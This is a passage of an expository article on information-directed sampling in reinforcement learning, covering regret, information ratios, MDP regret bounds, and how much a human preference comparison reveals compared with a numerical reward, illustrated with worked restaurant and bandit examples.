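# Information-directed exploration with rewards and with human comparisons

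## Exploration, rewards and comparisons

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves its decisions by acting and observing the results. Its data therefore depend on its own behaviour. An action can look poor only because the learner has hardly tried it, and it will keep looking poor as long as the learner avoids it. *Exploration* means trying such actions to learn more about them, while *exploitation* means taking the action that looks best so far. Most of the theory assumes that the learner receives a numerical reward after it acts, but in much practical work, including the training of chatbots, it receives only a person's preference between two results.

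For example, a diner chooses each evening between two restaurants. She knows that six meals in ten are good at the first. The second has just opened, and she considers every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely, so her chance of a good meal there tonight is 0.5. If she looks only at current averages, she will never try it. Trying it once lowers tonight's chance of a good meal by 0.1. If the meal is good, however, her estimate for the new restaurant rises to 2/3 and she switches; if it is bad, the estimate falls to 1/3 and she goes back. Averaged over both cases, her chance of a good meal on each later evening is 0.633 instead of 0.6. Three later evenings make up for the initial loss, even if she never experiments again.

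Programs can also get stuck on an inferior option. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, simulated a choice among three options with true success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, running each method ten thousand times for a thousand rounds. A greedy learner, which always takes the option with the highest current estimate, did not always settle on the best one. If the 0.7 option succeeded in its first two trials, its estimate was well above the 0.5 that the learner still assigned to the other two. Further trials only drew the estimate towards 0.7, so the learner kept choosing that option.

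### Environments, policies and regret

The diner's problem is a *bandit*, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). The learner picks one of several actions, or arms, collects a random reward, and then faces the same choice again. In many other tasks, an action changes the learner's situation, as when a robot takes a step. The theory therefore adds a *state*, which describes the learner's current situation. In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the probabilities of the next state and of the reward depend only on the current state and action.

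*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the finite-horizon version, in which the learner acts for H steps and then starts again. Each run of H steps is an *episode*, and its states and actions form a *trajectory*. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in every state at every step. A bandit is the special case with one state and one step.

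The learner does not know the environment's transition probabilities and rewards, so the Bayesian approach treats the environment as a random quantity. A *prior* distribution expresses what the learner initially believes, and Bayes' rule combines it with the data to give a *posterior*. If the diner starts from a uniform prior and has s good meals and f bad ones at the new restaurant, the posterior mean is (1 + s)/(2 + s + f). The earlier values of 2/3 and 1/3 came from this formula.

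*Regret* is the reward that a learner loses by not having known the best policy from the start. Write V(π) for the total reward that policy π earns in an episode on average. Over T episodes, with π_t the policy in episode t,

Regret(T) = Σ [V(best policy) − V(π_t)], summed over t = 1, …, T.

*Bayesian regret* averages this sum over all possible environments, weighted by the prior. A diner who knew the new restaurant's true success rate would always eat at the better of the two, and her success rate, averaged over the prior, would be 0.68. An evening at the familiar place therefore has an expected regret of 0.08, and a first visit to the new one has 0.18. The smaller loss can add up to more, because a diner who never explores incurs it every evening and her regret grows in proportion to T. Theorists look for rules whose regret grows more slowly, for instance with the square root of T, so that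 the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

### Measuring what an observation reveals

Regret gives the price of an action. For the knowledge that the action buys, the field borrows its measure from information theory. The *entropy* of an uncertain quantity X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

which is zero when one value is certain and largest when all values are equally likely. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in *bits*, natural logarithms in *nats*, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. The diner gives the new restaurant a probability of 0.4 of being the better one, so her uncertainty about which is better amounts to 0.97 bits, or 0.67 nats.

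The *mutual information* I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) is the average amount by which observing Y lowers the entropy of X. After a good meal, the probability that the new restaurant is better rises from 0.4 to 0.64; after a bad one, it falls to 0.16. The remaining entropy averages 0.79 bits over the two outcomes, so a visit to the new restaurant yields 0.18 bits (0.13 nats) of information about which restaurant is better. An evening at the familiar one yields none. In *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy (2017) proposed choosing the mix of actions with the smallest ratio of squared expected regret to information gain.

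How much information a learner needs depends on what it is trying to learn. The diner needs less than one bit to know which restaurant is better, whereas the exact success rate of the new one, a number anywhere between 0 and 1, has infinite entropy. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) conclude that a learner in a complex environment has to choose something smaller to learn. They also distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the environment, from aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if the learner knew it. The diner can find out how good the new restaurant is by visiting it more often, but will still be unsure how any particular meal will turn out.

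Proofs rely heavily on two properties of mutual information. The *chain rule* splits the information that a series of observations gives about X into a sum of what each observation adds to the earlier ones. The *data-processing inequality* guarantees that if Z depends on X only through Y, Z gives no more information about X than Y does.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a bound of this kind for learned rewards. If a designer describes what she wants in a k-bit message, any reward function the learner builds from that message alone contains at most k bits of information about the true one. A hundred yes-or-no answers give at most a hundred bits about the reward, and fewer if the answers are noisy or predictable. Similarly, a judge who privately scores two meals and reports only the winner reveals no more than the scores would have. The inequality no longer applies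 if the judge's answer also depends on the environment other than through the scores, so this condition needs checking.

### Optimism and Thompson sampling

Information-directed sampling has two older alternatives that are generally easier to compute. One is *optimism*, which means acting as if each uncertain arm were as good as the data plausibly allow. If an arm has been tried n times and its noise is no wider than that of a standard normal distribution, a common method is to add a bonus of √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) to its average reward so far, where δ is a small tolerated chance that the total is still below the arm's true average reward. The learner takes the arm with the highest total. Either the arm is as good as hoped, or the learner soon collects evidence against it and the bonus shrinks. This reasoning requires that an arm's outcomes tell the learner about that arm's own value. Optimism can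 also go wrong when an unattractive arm would reveal a lot about the others, because the bonus doesn't account for that information.

*Thompson sampling* draws one environment at random from the posterior, takes the action that would be best in it, and updates the posterior with the result. Thompson proposed it in 1933 for allocating patients between two medical treatments. The learner chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, so *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, also calls the method "probability matching". Our diner would visit the new restaurant with probability 0.4.

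In a worked example from Russo and colleagues, two arms have each been tried 1,000 times, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third has been tried five times, with two successes. Thompson sampling picks the three with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. A learner that explored by occasionally picking an arm uniformly at random would, on those occasions, pick the second arm as often as the third, even though the second is almost certainly worse than the first. However, *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) notes that existing theory does not make explicit which trade-off between exploring and exploiting guides Thompson sampling.

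### One bit instead of a reward

All of this assumes a numerical reward after every action. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) begins with the many applications where nobody can supply one. For example, a crowd worker who can't score an item's quality can still say which of two items she prefers, and the Xbox ranking system rates players from the duels they win and lose.

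In the protocol of Qi and colleagues the learner chooses two policies in each episode, runs both from the same starting state, and receives one bit in return: which of the two trajectories a person prefers. Rewards still exist in this model, but the learner never sees them. What connects them to the answer is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. If the two trajectories have total rewards r1 and r2, then

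P(second preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r2 − r1))).

When two trajectories have equal rewards, the person is equally likely to choose either. The probability of choosing the better one is 73 per cent when the rewards differ by 1, 88 per cent when they differ by 2, and more than 99 per cent when they differ by 5. At that point, asking again reveals almost nothing, an effect called saturation. Because the formula uses only the difference, adding ten to both rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged, so no number of comparisons can establish whether both trajectories were excellent or both were dreadful.

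When each episode has a single step, the protocol becomes the *dueling bandit*, in which the learner picks a pair of arms and observes which one wins. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) uses a general form of this problem, where a table gives the probability that the first arm in each pair beats the second, and each duel is decided at random with that probability. The table need not come from rewards. It may contain cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, and then "the best arm" has no clear meaning. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each arm has a single score and that the arm with the higher score is more likely to win, which rules out cycles.

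A learner needs many duels to tell apart two arms with similar rewards. If the rewards differ by 0.2, the better arm has a 55 per cent chance of winning each duel, and by the standard Hoeffding bound it takes about 740 duels to distinguish that from an even contest with 95 per cent confidence.

Regret is also defined differently with comparisons, because the learner plays two arms at once. The usual definition, as Busa-Fekete and colleagues give it, takes the probability that the best arm would beat each of the two arms, subtracts one half, and averages the results. If there is a single best arm, the only duel without regret is that arm against itself, but the outcome is a fair coin toss in every environment and so carries no information. The learner therefore has to include a worse arm to learn anything, whereas a learner that observes rewards can improve its estimate of the best arm while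 playing it. The regret formula of Qi and colleagues counts only one policy per episode although the learner runs two, so regret figures under the two definitions are not directly comparable.

### Language models and the penalty for drifting

The best-known use of comparison feedback is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) for language models. The state is now a prompt x, the action is a whole answer a, and the policy π is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible answer. This is a dueling bandit in which a new context, the prompt, precedes each duel. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, describe the standard pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a model on answers written by people, which yields a reference model π_ref. They fit a reward function r to human comparisons under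 the Bradley–Terry model, and then train the policy to maximise

E[r(x, a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term penalizes the new policy for differing from the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) over answers from the new policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r(x, a)/β) and rescales so the probabilities sum to one.

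The best β for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, was around 0.01 to 0.02. At β = 0.02, if an answer's reward exceeds another's by 0.1, this multiplies its probability relative to the other by e⁵, or about 148. An error of 0.1 in the learned reward has the same effect. Comparisons don't reveal absolute reward levels, but this does no harm here, because adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the best policy.

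Most implementations of RLHF are offline, meaning that developers collect the comparisons once, from fixed models, and train on that set. In the online version, the current model keeps producing new answers for people to compare. Choosing which pair to show them is an exploration problem like the diner's, except that each trial needs two answers. An optimistic bonus for a single uncertain answer is no longer enough to make that choice. As Li and Yan stress, the feedback concerns a difference between answers, so the learner has to find the pairs whose uncertain difference matters for improving the policy. A single draw in Thompson sampling supplies only one of the two answers needed. Information-directed sampling explicitly accounts for what an observation reveals, but Qi and colleagues note that its earlier versions all relied on rewards the learner could see. This leaves the question of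 which parts of an exploration rule built for observed rewards still work when the learner receives only comparisons.

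## Information-directed sampling in Markov decision processes

The diner in the previous section has an expected regret of 0.08 if she eats at the familiar restaurant tonight and 0.18 if she tries the new one. Only trying the new one would give her information about which is better, about 0.126 nats. Information-directed sampling (IDS) chooses between such options using the ratio of squared expected regret to information gain. Russo and Van Roy proposed it for bandits, and the versions for MDPs build on the same ratio.

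For each action a, the learner computes two numbers from its posterior. One is the expected regret Δ(a). The other is the information gain g(a), the mutual information between the identity of the best action and the next observation. The learner then chooses the probabilities π with which it draws its next action so as to minimise

Γ(π) = Δ(π)² / g(π),

where Δ(π) and g(π) are the averages of Δ(a) and g(a) under π. Γ is the *information ratio*, the squared regret that the learner pays per nat of information.

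If the diner visits the new restaurant with probability q, her expected regret is 0.08 + 0.10q and her information gain is 0.126q. The ratio is smallest at q = 0.8, where it is about 0.25. Thompson sampling goes there with probability 0.4 and has a ratio of 0.28. In general, suppose one option reveals nothing and has expected regret a, while a second option has a larger regret c and reveals something. IDS then takes the second with probability a/(c − a), or always if that number exceeds 1. This probability doesn't depend on how much the second option reveals. As the diner becomes surer that the familiar place is better, a shrinks and she experiments less. She does so because the ratio squares the regret. If she minimised Δ/g instead, the best q would be 1 for any positive a, and she would keep going to the new restaurant however unlikely it was to be better.

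IDS must be able to randomise. Russo and Van Roy show this with two arms, one known to succeed half the time and another whose success rate is either 3/4 or 1/4. Suppose a rule chooses an arm deterministically from the posterior. If it ever picks the known arm, it learns nothing, so the posterior doesn't change and the rule picks that arm forever. If it picks the other arm whatever the posterior, it continues even when that arm is worse. For some prior, either kind of rule has regret that grows in proportion to time. IDS never needs to randomise between more than two actions, because some mixture of at most two always minimises the ratio.

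### From the ratio to a bound on regret

By the definition of the ratio, the expected regret in round t equals √(Γ_t · g_t). Suppose that Γ_t never exceeds some number Γ*. Then the regret over T rounds is at most √Γ* times the sum of the terms √g_t, averaged over histories. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a sum of T square roots is at most the square root of T times the sum of the numbers under the roots, so

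Regret(T) ≤ √(Γ* · T · Σ E[g_t]).

What remains is the total information. Each g_t is the expected fall in the entropy of the best action A* during one round. By the chain rule, these falls add up to the information that the whole history gives about A*, and a learner can't remove more uncertainty than it had at the start. The sum is therefore at most the initial entropy H(A*), which gives

Regret(T) ≤ √(Γ* · H(A*) · T).

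The argument applies to any way of choosing actions, but IDS keeps the ratio small. Russo and Van Roy show that, when rewards span a range of at most 1, the ratio of IDS is at most K/2 with K actions, d/2 if the average reward is a linear function of d unknown numbers, and 1/2 if every action reveals what all the others would have earned. For the diner, K/2 is 1 and the entropy is 0.673 nats, so her regret after T evenings is at most √(0.673T). Never exploring gives a regret of 0.08T, so the bound for IDS is lower only from the 106th evening.

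These ceilings come from an analysis of Thompson sampling. IDS minimises the ratio, so its ratio can't be larger than Thompson sampling's, and any ceiling on the latter also applies to IDS. The proof is short, but the resulting bounds can't show that IDS is better, so Russo and Van Roy use examples to show this.

### The revealing action

In one of them, the learner has actions 1 to K and an extra action 0. A number θ is drawn uniformly at random from 1 to K. Action θ gives a reward of 1, and the other actions from 1 to K give 0. Action 0 gives 1/(2θ), so trying it once reveals θ, but its reward is at most 1/2, so it is never the best action.

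With K = 100, a numbered action has an expected regret of 0.99 and yields only 0.056 nats of information, because it will almost certainly fail and rule out just one of the 100 candidates. Its information ratio is 17.5. Action 0 has an expected regret of 0.974 and yields the full 4.61 nats, for a ratio of 0.21. IDS therefore chooses action 0, learns which action wins, and incurs no regret afterwards.

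Thompson sampling never takes action 0, because it only plays actions that are optimal in some environment it might draw. Optimism doesn't either, since any untried number might still pay 1. Because both consider only actions that could turn out to be best, they try the numbered actions one at a time and fail 49.5 times on average before they find the one that pays 1. Even a greedy learner would do better here, because action 0 has a higher average reward (0.026) than any numbered action (0.01).

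Russo and Van Roy call the example somewhat contrived and add a second that is closer to practice. In the second example, the reward depends on only one of d features, and an action may spread its weight over several features. Thompson sampling and optimism test one feature at a time and may need d rounds. IDS puts weight on half of the remaining candidates, checks whether the reward is zero, and discards the half this rules out. With 1,024 features, it needs ten rounds.

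Another of their examples shows why it matters what the learner seeks information about. A shop can show a customer any selection from 100 products. She takes the one she likes best, and the shop earns 1 if it is her favourite of all, 1/2 if it is her second choice, 1/3 if it is her third, and so on. The shop doesn't know her ranking and doesn't need to, because showing everything is always optimal. Suppose it instead maximises expected reward plus 0.2 times the information, in nats, about the complete ranking. In the first round it shows everything and learns her favourite. In the second it withholds the favourite to learn her second choice, and it continues in this way until round 11, by which time it has lost about 7.1 in reward. IDS with the best action as its target would never have experimented, because the shop already knows the best action. In an MDP, there is far more that a learner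 could usefully ignore.

### Choosing among whole policies

Hao and Lattimore (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning*, carried the principle over to MDPs with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. The learner now chooses a policy for each of L episodes, and observes the trajectory. The ratio becomes

Γ(π, χ) = (E[V(best policy) − V(π)])² / I(χ; trajectory of π),

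with both parts computed under the current posterior. The letter χ stands for the *learning target*, the quantity about which the learner counts information. In the bandit rule this was the best action. The version that Hao and Lattimore call vanilla IDS uses the whole environment instead, which means every transition probability.

The earlier derivation goes through unchanged and bounds the regret by √(Γ* · I · L), where I is the information that all L episodes give about the environment. Two further steps make this concrete. One is a ceiling on the ratio, again by way of Thompson sampling. Imagine an average environment, whose transition probabilities are the posterior means. Thompson sampling's policy and the truly best policy have the same distribution under the posterior, so they earn the same in the average environment in expectation. The regret of Thompson sampling then splits into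 two differences, each between what a policy earns in the true environment and what it earns in the average one. Such a difference can only come from errors in the transition probabilities. An error at one step affects at most H units of later reward, and Pinsker's inequality limits the effect by the square root of half the KL divergence between the true and the average probabilities. Summed over the steps of an episode, the expected divergences equal the information gain exactly, provided that the prior treats the transitions at different steps as independent. After another use of Cauchy–Schwarz over the SAH combinations of state, action and step, Hao and Lattimore obtain

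Γ* ≤ 2SAH³.

The other step limits the total information to 2S²AH log(SLH). Together, the two steps give a Bayesian regret of at most √(8S³A²H⁴L log(SLH)). This was the first bound for vanilla IDS in MDPs that grows more slowly than L and doesn't depend on a particular prior, although the learner must still know the prior. Earlier work by Lu and Van Roy required Dirichlet priors.

Vanilla IDS is impractical in all but the smallest MDPs. In a bandit, the learner can easily find the best mixture of two actions, but in an MDP it has to find the best mixture of two policies. With ten states, four actions and five steps, a deterministic policy makes 50 separate choices among four actions, so there are 4⁵⁰ (about 10³⁰) such policies. Reinforcement learning normally avoids searching through them by *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the last step and finds the best action in each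 state given what follows. Dynamic programming requires an objective that is a sum over steps, so it can't be applied directly to the ratio that IDS minimizes.

### Adding information to the reward

The remedy of Hao and Lattimore is to replace the ratio by a sum. Their regularised IDS picks the policy that maximises

E[V(π)] + λ · I(environment; trajectory of π),

where λ sets the price of information. The chain rule splits the second term into contributions from the individual steps, and each contribution can join the reward of that step:

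r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + λ · E[KL(P(· | s, a) ‖ P̄(· | s, a))].

Here P is the distribution of the next state in an environment drawn from the posterior, P̄ is its posterior mean, and the expectation is over such draws. The learner samples environments from its posterior, estimates the bonus and the average environment from the samples, and uses both in ordinary dynamic programming. This propagates the bonus back to earlier steps like any other reward, so the learner can plan to pass through several uninformative states to reach an informative one.

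The bonus measures disagreement within the posterior. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, one under which an action always leads left and one under which it always leads right. Their average prediction is an even split, and the bonus is λ times 0.69 nats. If both hypotheses predict an even split, the outcome is just as hard to predict, but the bonus is zero because observing it would not help tell the hypotheses apart. If one puts the chance of going left at 60 per cent and the other at 40, the bonus is λ times 0.02 nats. This KL term rewards the learner for divergence between possible environments, whereas the one in the RLHF objective penalises a policy for moving away from a reference model.

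Minimising a sum can work as well as minimising a ratio because, for any positive λ, √(Γ · I) ≤ Γ/(4λ) + λI. In each episode, vanilla IDS would therefore have regret of at most Γ*/(4λ) plus λ times its information gain. Regularised IDS minimises regret minus λ times information gain, so it satisfies the same inequality with its own information gain. Summing over L episodes bounds the total regret by LΓ*/(4λ) plus λ times the total information gain. A λ of the order of √(LΓ*/I), where I is now the total information gain, balances the two terms. The bound in Hao and Lattimore's theorem is only √1.5 times the general bound for vanilla IDS.

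However, the value of λ that they suggest for practice is very large, about 375 for the small MDP with ten states and a million episodes. The 60–40 disagreement above is then worth 7.5 units of reward at a single step, while a whole episode can earn at most 5. At first the learner therefore chooses actions almost entirely for information, and reward becomes the main influence only as the posterior narrows. A practitioner would probably tune λ instead, but then the theorem would no longer apply.

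### Learning a coarser environment

The regularised rule still counts information about every transition probability, so it has the same weakness as the shop that wanted to know the complete ranking. Many of these probabilities don't affect which policy is best. For example, if two states lead to the same future reward, the learner doesn't need to know which of them an action reaches.

Hao and Lattimore exploit this with rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that asks how many bits suffice to describe something to within a given error. They divide all possible environments into cells. If two environments share a cell, the best policy for the first earns at most ε less in the second than in the first. From the index of the cell they construct a *surrogate environment*, and surrogate IDS minimises

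(expected regret − ε)² / information gain about the surrogate.

The surrogate depends on the true environment only through the cell index, so by the data-processing inequality, the information about the surrogate is at most the information about the index. Using the surrogate adds at most ε to the regret per episode, or at most 1 in total if ε = 1/L.

The regret bound improves because the number of cells is limited. Its logarithm is at most SAH log(4H²/ε), roughly one number for each combination of state, action and step. The whole environment has a distribution over S next states for each combination. The upper bound on the ratio stays at 2SAH³, and the regret bound falls from order √(S³A²H⁴L) to √(S²A²H⁴L), ignoring logarithms. The same method covers *linear MDPs*, in which transition probabilities are linear in d known features of the state and action. A linear MDP may have infinitely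 many states, so learning the whole environment could take unlimited information, but the surrogate bound, of order √(H⁴d²L), doesn't depend on the number of states.

The version of IDS with the better bound is impractical because finding the surrogate environment takes a grid search, which Hao and Lattimore acknowledge is inefficient, and the practical version has a weaker bound. They also prove that Thompson sampling satisfies the surrogate bound without constructing a surrogate, so their theory gives no reason to prefer IDS to Thompson sampling for ordinary MDPs. The reasons to prefer IDS come from problems with unusual information structures, such as the revealing action, or sparse linear bandits, where IDS has provably better bounds.

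### How many episodes the bounds require

For S = 10, A = 4 and H = 5, the information ratio is at most 2 · 10 · 4 · 125 = 10,000. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so no learner can lose more than 5 per episode, or H·L in total. The bound for vanilla IDS is informative only once it drops below that total. With the theorem's constant of 8, this takes about 70 million episodes. Multiplying the two intermediate results directly gives a constant of 4, which reduces the number to about 34 million. The theorem as stated guarantees an average loss of at most a tenth of the maximum only after more than 8 billion episodes.

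The surrogate bound drops below H·L after about 1.4 million episodes. According to the known lower bound, no method can achieve regret of smaller order than √(SAH³L) on every MDP of this size, and a method that attained this rate with a constant of 1 would get below H·L after 200 episodes. Much of the gap may come from the proofs rather than from how IDS behaves. Hao and Lattimore say that their bounds are not the best available and conjecture that surrogate IDS can attain the optimal rate. Their bounds show that regret grows no faster than the square root of L, but don't predict how quickly IDS learns in practice.

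### Rewards that the learner already knows

Hao and Lattimore assume that the reward function is deterministic and known to the learner in advance, so only the transitions are uncertain. Observing rewards therefore gives the learner no information beyond the states and actions, and the information term in their ratio measures only what it learns about the transitions. In a bandit, this learner would have nothing to learn, because it would already know which arm has the highest reward.

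This matters for comparisons, which mainly give the learner information about rewards. If rewards were unknown but visible at every step, and the priors were independent, the chain rule would simply add a second KL term to r′, for the distribution of the reward at that step. But a preference between two complete trajectories depends on their total rewards, so the information it provides doesn't split into one term per step, and the technique that makes regularised IDS computable doesn't carry over directly. A later section describes the attempt to adapt it.

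### Deciding one step at a time

A cheaper alternative forms a ratio at each step instead of each episode. Lu and colleagues call it value-IDS, and Hao and Lattimore discuss it as conditional IDS. In the current state s, the learner chooses a distribution over actions that minimises

(E[V*(s) − Q*(s, a)])² / I(χ; a, Q*(s, a)).

V*(s) is the reward the best policy would collect from s onwards, and Q*(s, a) is the reward the learner would collect if it took action a in s and followed the best policy afterwards. Both are unknown, so the learner averages over its posterior. The information term is calculated as if the learner observed Q*(s, a) itself after acting, instead of the longer and noisier evidence it will actually receive. With four actions, there are only six pairs of actions to examine.

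Lu and colleagues leave the learning target open here too. It can be a policy, in which case the learner looks for information about how to act, or it can be an approximation to the function Q* or to a set of other predictions. They recommend predictions as the target when the learner will use them in different ways over time, as when it faces several tasks.

Hao and Lattimore point out that this convenient method has no regret guarantee, and that Hao has since demonstrated its theoretical limits in contextual bandits. The method can run into trouble because it weighs regret and information only in the present state. It doesn't consider whether it could gain the same information with less regret in a state two steps ahead, or whether the information would be useful in states it will meet in later episodes.

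### Doing without a prior

Every guarantee so far is an average over a prior that the learner knows. If the prior is wrong, the posterior doesn't measure the learner's uncertainty correctly, so neither the numerator nor the denominator of the ratio is meaningful. In *Optimistic Information-Directed Sampling*, Neu, Papini and Schwartz (2024) avoid this problem for contextual bandits, in which the learner sees a context before each choice. They use losses instead of rewards and assume that a known collection of models contains the correct one.

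Their learner starts from any distribution over the models. Each round it multiplies a model's weight by two factors. The first is the likelihood of the observed loss under that model, raised to a power below 1. The second is exp(−c · ℓ*), where ℓ* is the lowest loss that the model permits in the present context and c is a small constant. The second factor favours models in which a good action exists, so the optimism applies to models rather than actions. The learner uses the resulting "optimistic posterior" to compute substitutes for the expected regret and the information gain, and minimises their ratio as before. The substitute for the information gain uses the squared Hellinger distance where ordinary IDS uses KL divergence, because the proof relies on the triangle inequality, which KL divergence doesn't satisfy.

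With K actions, N models and T rounds, Neu and colleagues prove a regret of at most √((320K + 21) T log N), whichever model is true. The rate is the best possible, but the constants are much larger than in the Bayesian theory. With four actions and a hundred models, this bound becomes smaller than the largest possible loss after about 6,000 rounds, while the Bayesian bound, for which the ratio is at most K, does so after about 20. Neu and colleagues also show that if the best policy never incurs a loss, the regret stays below a constant however long the learner continues.

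A second version replaces the ratio with a difference, regret minus a multiple of information, as in regularised IDS. This connects the method to the *decision-estimation coefficient*, a measure of difficulty that Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021. The coefficient takes the worst case over all models in the collection, including those the data have made implausible. Neu and colleagues average over the optimistic posterior instead, so their learner can benefit when the problem is easy. They take no position on whether the ratio or the difference is better. Foster and colleagues constructed problems in which the ratio is infinite and the difference is not. Neu and colleagues think this argument overlooks work by Lattimore and György, who pointed out that squared regret only suits problems in which regret grows like √T, and that harder problems need a different power.

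A follow-up, *Sparse Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (Schwartz, Flynn and Neu, 2025), treats linear bandits with many features, few of which matter. It reports the first algorithm with optimal worst-case regret both when data are plentiful and when they are scarce. Neither paper has a comparable result for MDPs. Neu and colleagues expect their general bound to extend to much broader problems, including those with richer observations, but could prove an improvement on earlier theory only for contextual bandits.

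### Starting from recorded data

In practice, a learner often begins with recorded data. Chen (2026), in *Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, adapts IDS to this situation by conditioning everything on that data, so that the learner counts only information it doesn't yet have. Chen reverses Hao and Lattimore's assumptions, so the transitions are known and the reward at each step is an unknown linear function of d features. The learner observes this reward with Gaussian noise.

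In this model the information from one step has a simple formula, ½ log(1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where φ contains the features of the state and action and Λ summarises the prior and all the data so far. With a single feature equal to 1 and a prior precision of 1, the first observation yields 0.35 nats. After 99 recorded observations, another yields 0.005. The usual combination of Cauchy–Schwarz and the chain rule then bounds the regret over T online episodes by, up to logarithms,

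H · d · min{√T, T√(C/N)},

where N is the number of recorded samples. The second expression becomes small if there are many of them and they cover the situations that the learner will meet. The coefficient C measures this coverage, but for the states and actions that IDS itself will visit, so nobody can compute it before running the algorithm.

Chen also constructs a variant of the revealing-action example. The world is in one of two modes, and the recorded data leave only a small probability p that it is the rarer one. A default action gives a reward of 1 in both modes. A second action gives 0.2 in the common mode and 2 in the rare one. A probe reveals the mode and gives 0.85 in the common mode and 1.85 in the rare one, which is 0.15 less than the best action in each. Thompson sampling never uses the probe. In simulations of 500 rounds with p = 0.0066, average total regret was 1.79 for Thompson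 sampling, 3.31 for both a greedy learner and an optimistic one, and 0.15 for IDS.

The size of this advantage depends on p and on whether the rule may randomise. At the three larger values of p that Chen tested, the greedy learner also lost only 0.15, because the probe then has the highest expected reward. Chen's IDS must choose a single action in this experiment, and by convention any action with positive regret and no information has an infinite ratio. It therefore never takes the default action until the mode is certain, however small p is. With p = 0.0066, sticking to the default loses less than one probe does if fewer than 23 rounds remain. Russo and Van Roy's rule, which may randomise, would probe with a probability of about 0.05 per round by the formula a/(c − a), and would lose about 0.29 in total, which is still far less than Thompson sampling loses.

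The evidence from larger problems is mixed. In a linear bandit with misleading recorded data, Chen used a variant that adds 0.5 to the information gain in the ratio. With 20 recorded samples, it lost 3.57 over 200 rounds, compared with 4.80 for optimism and 10.64 for Thompson sampling. With 100 samples, the recorded data were accurate enough, and the variant lost more (0.641) than Thompson sampling (0.445) or optimism (0.113). Chen's regret bound also gives this variant little support, because the added constant contributes a term proportional to T.

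On simulated robot tasks from D4RL, a standard test collection for learning from recorded data, Chen used the disagreement among a group of neural networks in place of the posterior. The method had the highest score on four of six tasks and a total of 648.9, compared with 633.2 for BOORL, an earlier method based on probability matching, as in Thompson sampling. BOORL would have the higher total without one task, in which a two-legged robot learns to walk, and each of Chen's scores is an average of only three runs.

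## What one comparison reveals compared with one reward

Replacing rewards with comparisons changes the information gain in the information ratio, and a small example shows by how much.

Suppose an option's reward is either 0 or 2, with equal probability. The learner's uncertainty, measured as entropy, is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The learner first takes a direct reading of the reward, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1. By Bayes' rule, a reading of y makes the odds of 2 against 0 equal to exp(2y − 2). A reading of 2 raises the probability of the higher reward to 0.88, while a reading of 1 leaves it at 0.5. The remaining entropy, averaged numerically over all possible readings, is 0.356 nats, so one reading reveals 0.337 nats on average.

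Suppose a person instead compares the option with a partner whose reward the learner knows to be 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the option wins with probability 0.5 if its reward is 0 and 0.881 if its reward is 2, or 0.690 on average. The entropy of the answer is therefore 0.619 nats. Even if the learner knew the option's reward, the judge's randomness would leave an entropy of 0.693 nats for a reward of 0 and 0.365 nats for a reward of 2, or 0.529 nats on average. The comparison reveals the difference, 0.090 nats.

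With a partner whose reward is −5, the gap is 5 or 7, and the option wins with probability 0.9933 or 0.9991. The answer has an entropy of 0.02498 nats, of which 0.02373 comes from the judge's randomness, leaving 0.00125 nats of information about the option's reward. The option wins 99.6% of the time, and a win raises the probability of the higher reward only from 0.5 to 0.501. A loss would lower it to 0.12.

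| Observation | Chance that the option wins | Information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | – | 0.337 |
| Comparison, partner at 1 | 0.269 or 0.731 | 0.111 |
| Comparison, partner at 0 | 0.500 or 0.881 | 0.090 |
| Comparison, partner at −5 | 0.9933 or 0.9991 | 0.00125 |

A comparison reveals the most when the partner's reward is midway between the option's two possible rewards, and even then it reveals only a third as much as a reading. A comparison with the partner at −5 reveals 1/72 as much as one with the partner at 0. Because repeated answers partly overlap in what they reveal, the learner would need at least four comparisons with the partner at 0, or at least 270 with the partner at −5, to match one reading. If the partner's reward is also uncertain, for example 0 or 2 independently of the option's reward, a comparison reveals 0.074 nats about the option.

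### At most one bit

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it reveals at most one bit (0.693 nats). In the example, a reading has the same limit because only two rewards are possible. If the reward could be any of 100 equally likely scores, an exact reading would reveal 6.6 bits, while a comparison would still reveal at most one.

Together with the data-processing inequality, this makes scores look better than comparisons whenever people can supply them. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether this reasoning holds for people in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* They ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each with 100 subjects who either gave numerical answers or picked the larger of two quantities. The tasks included estimating distances between cities and judging people's ages from photographs. The researchers then converted the numerical answers into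 comparisons and counted errors.

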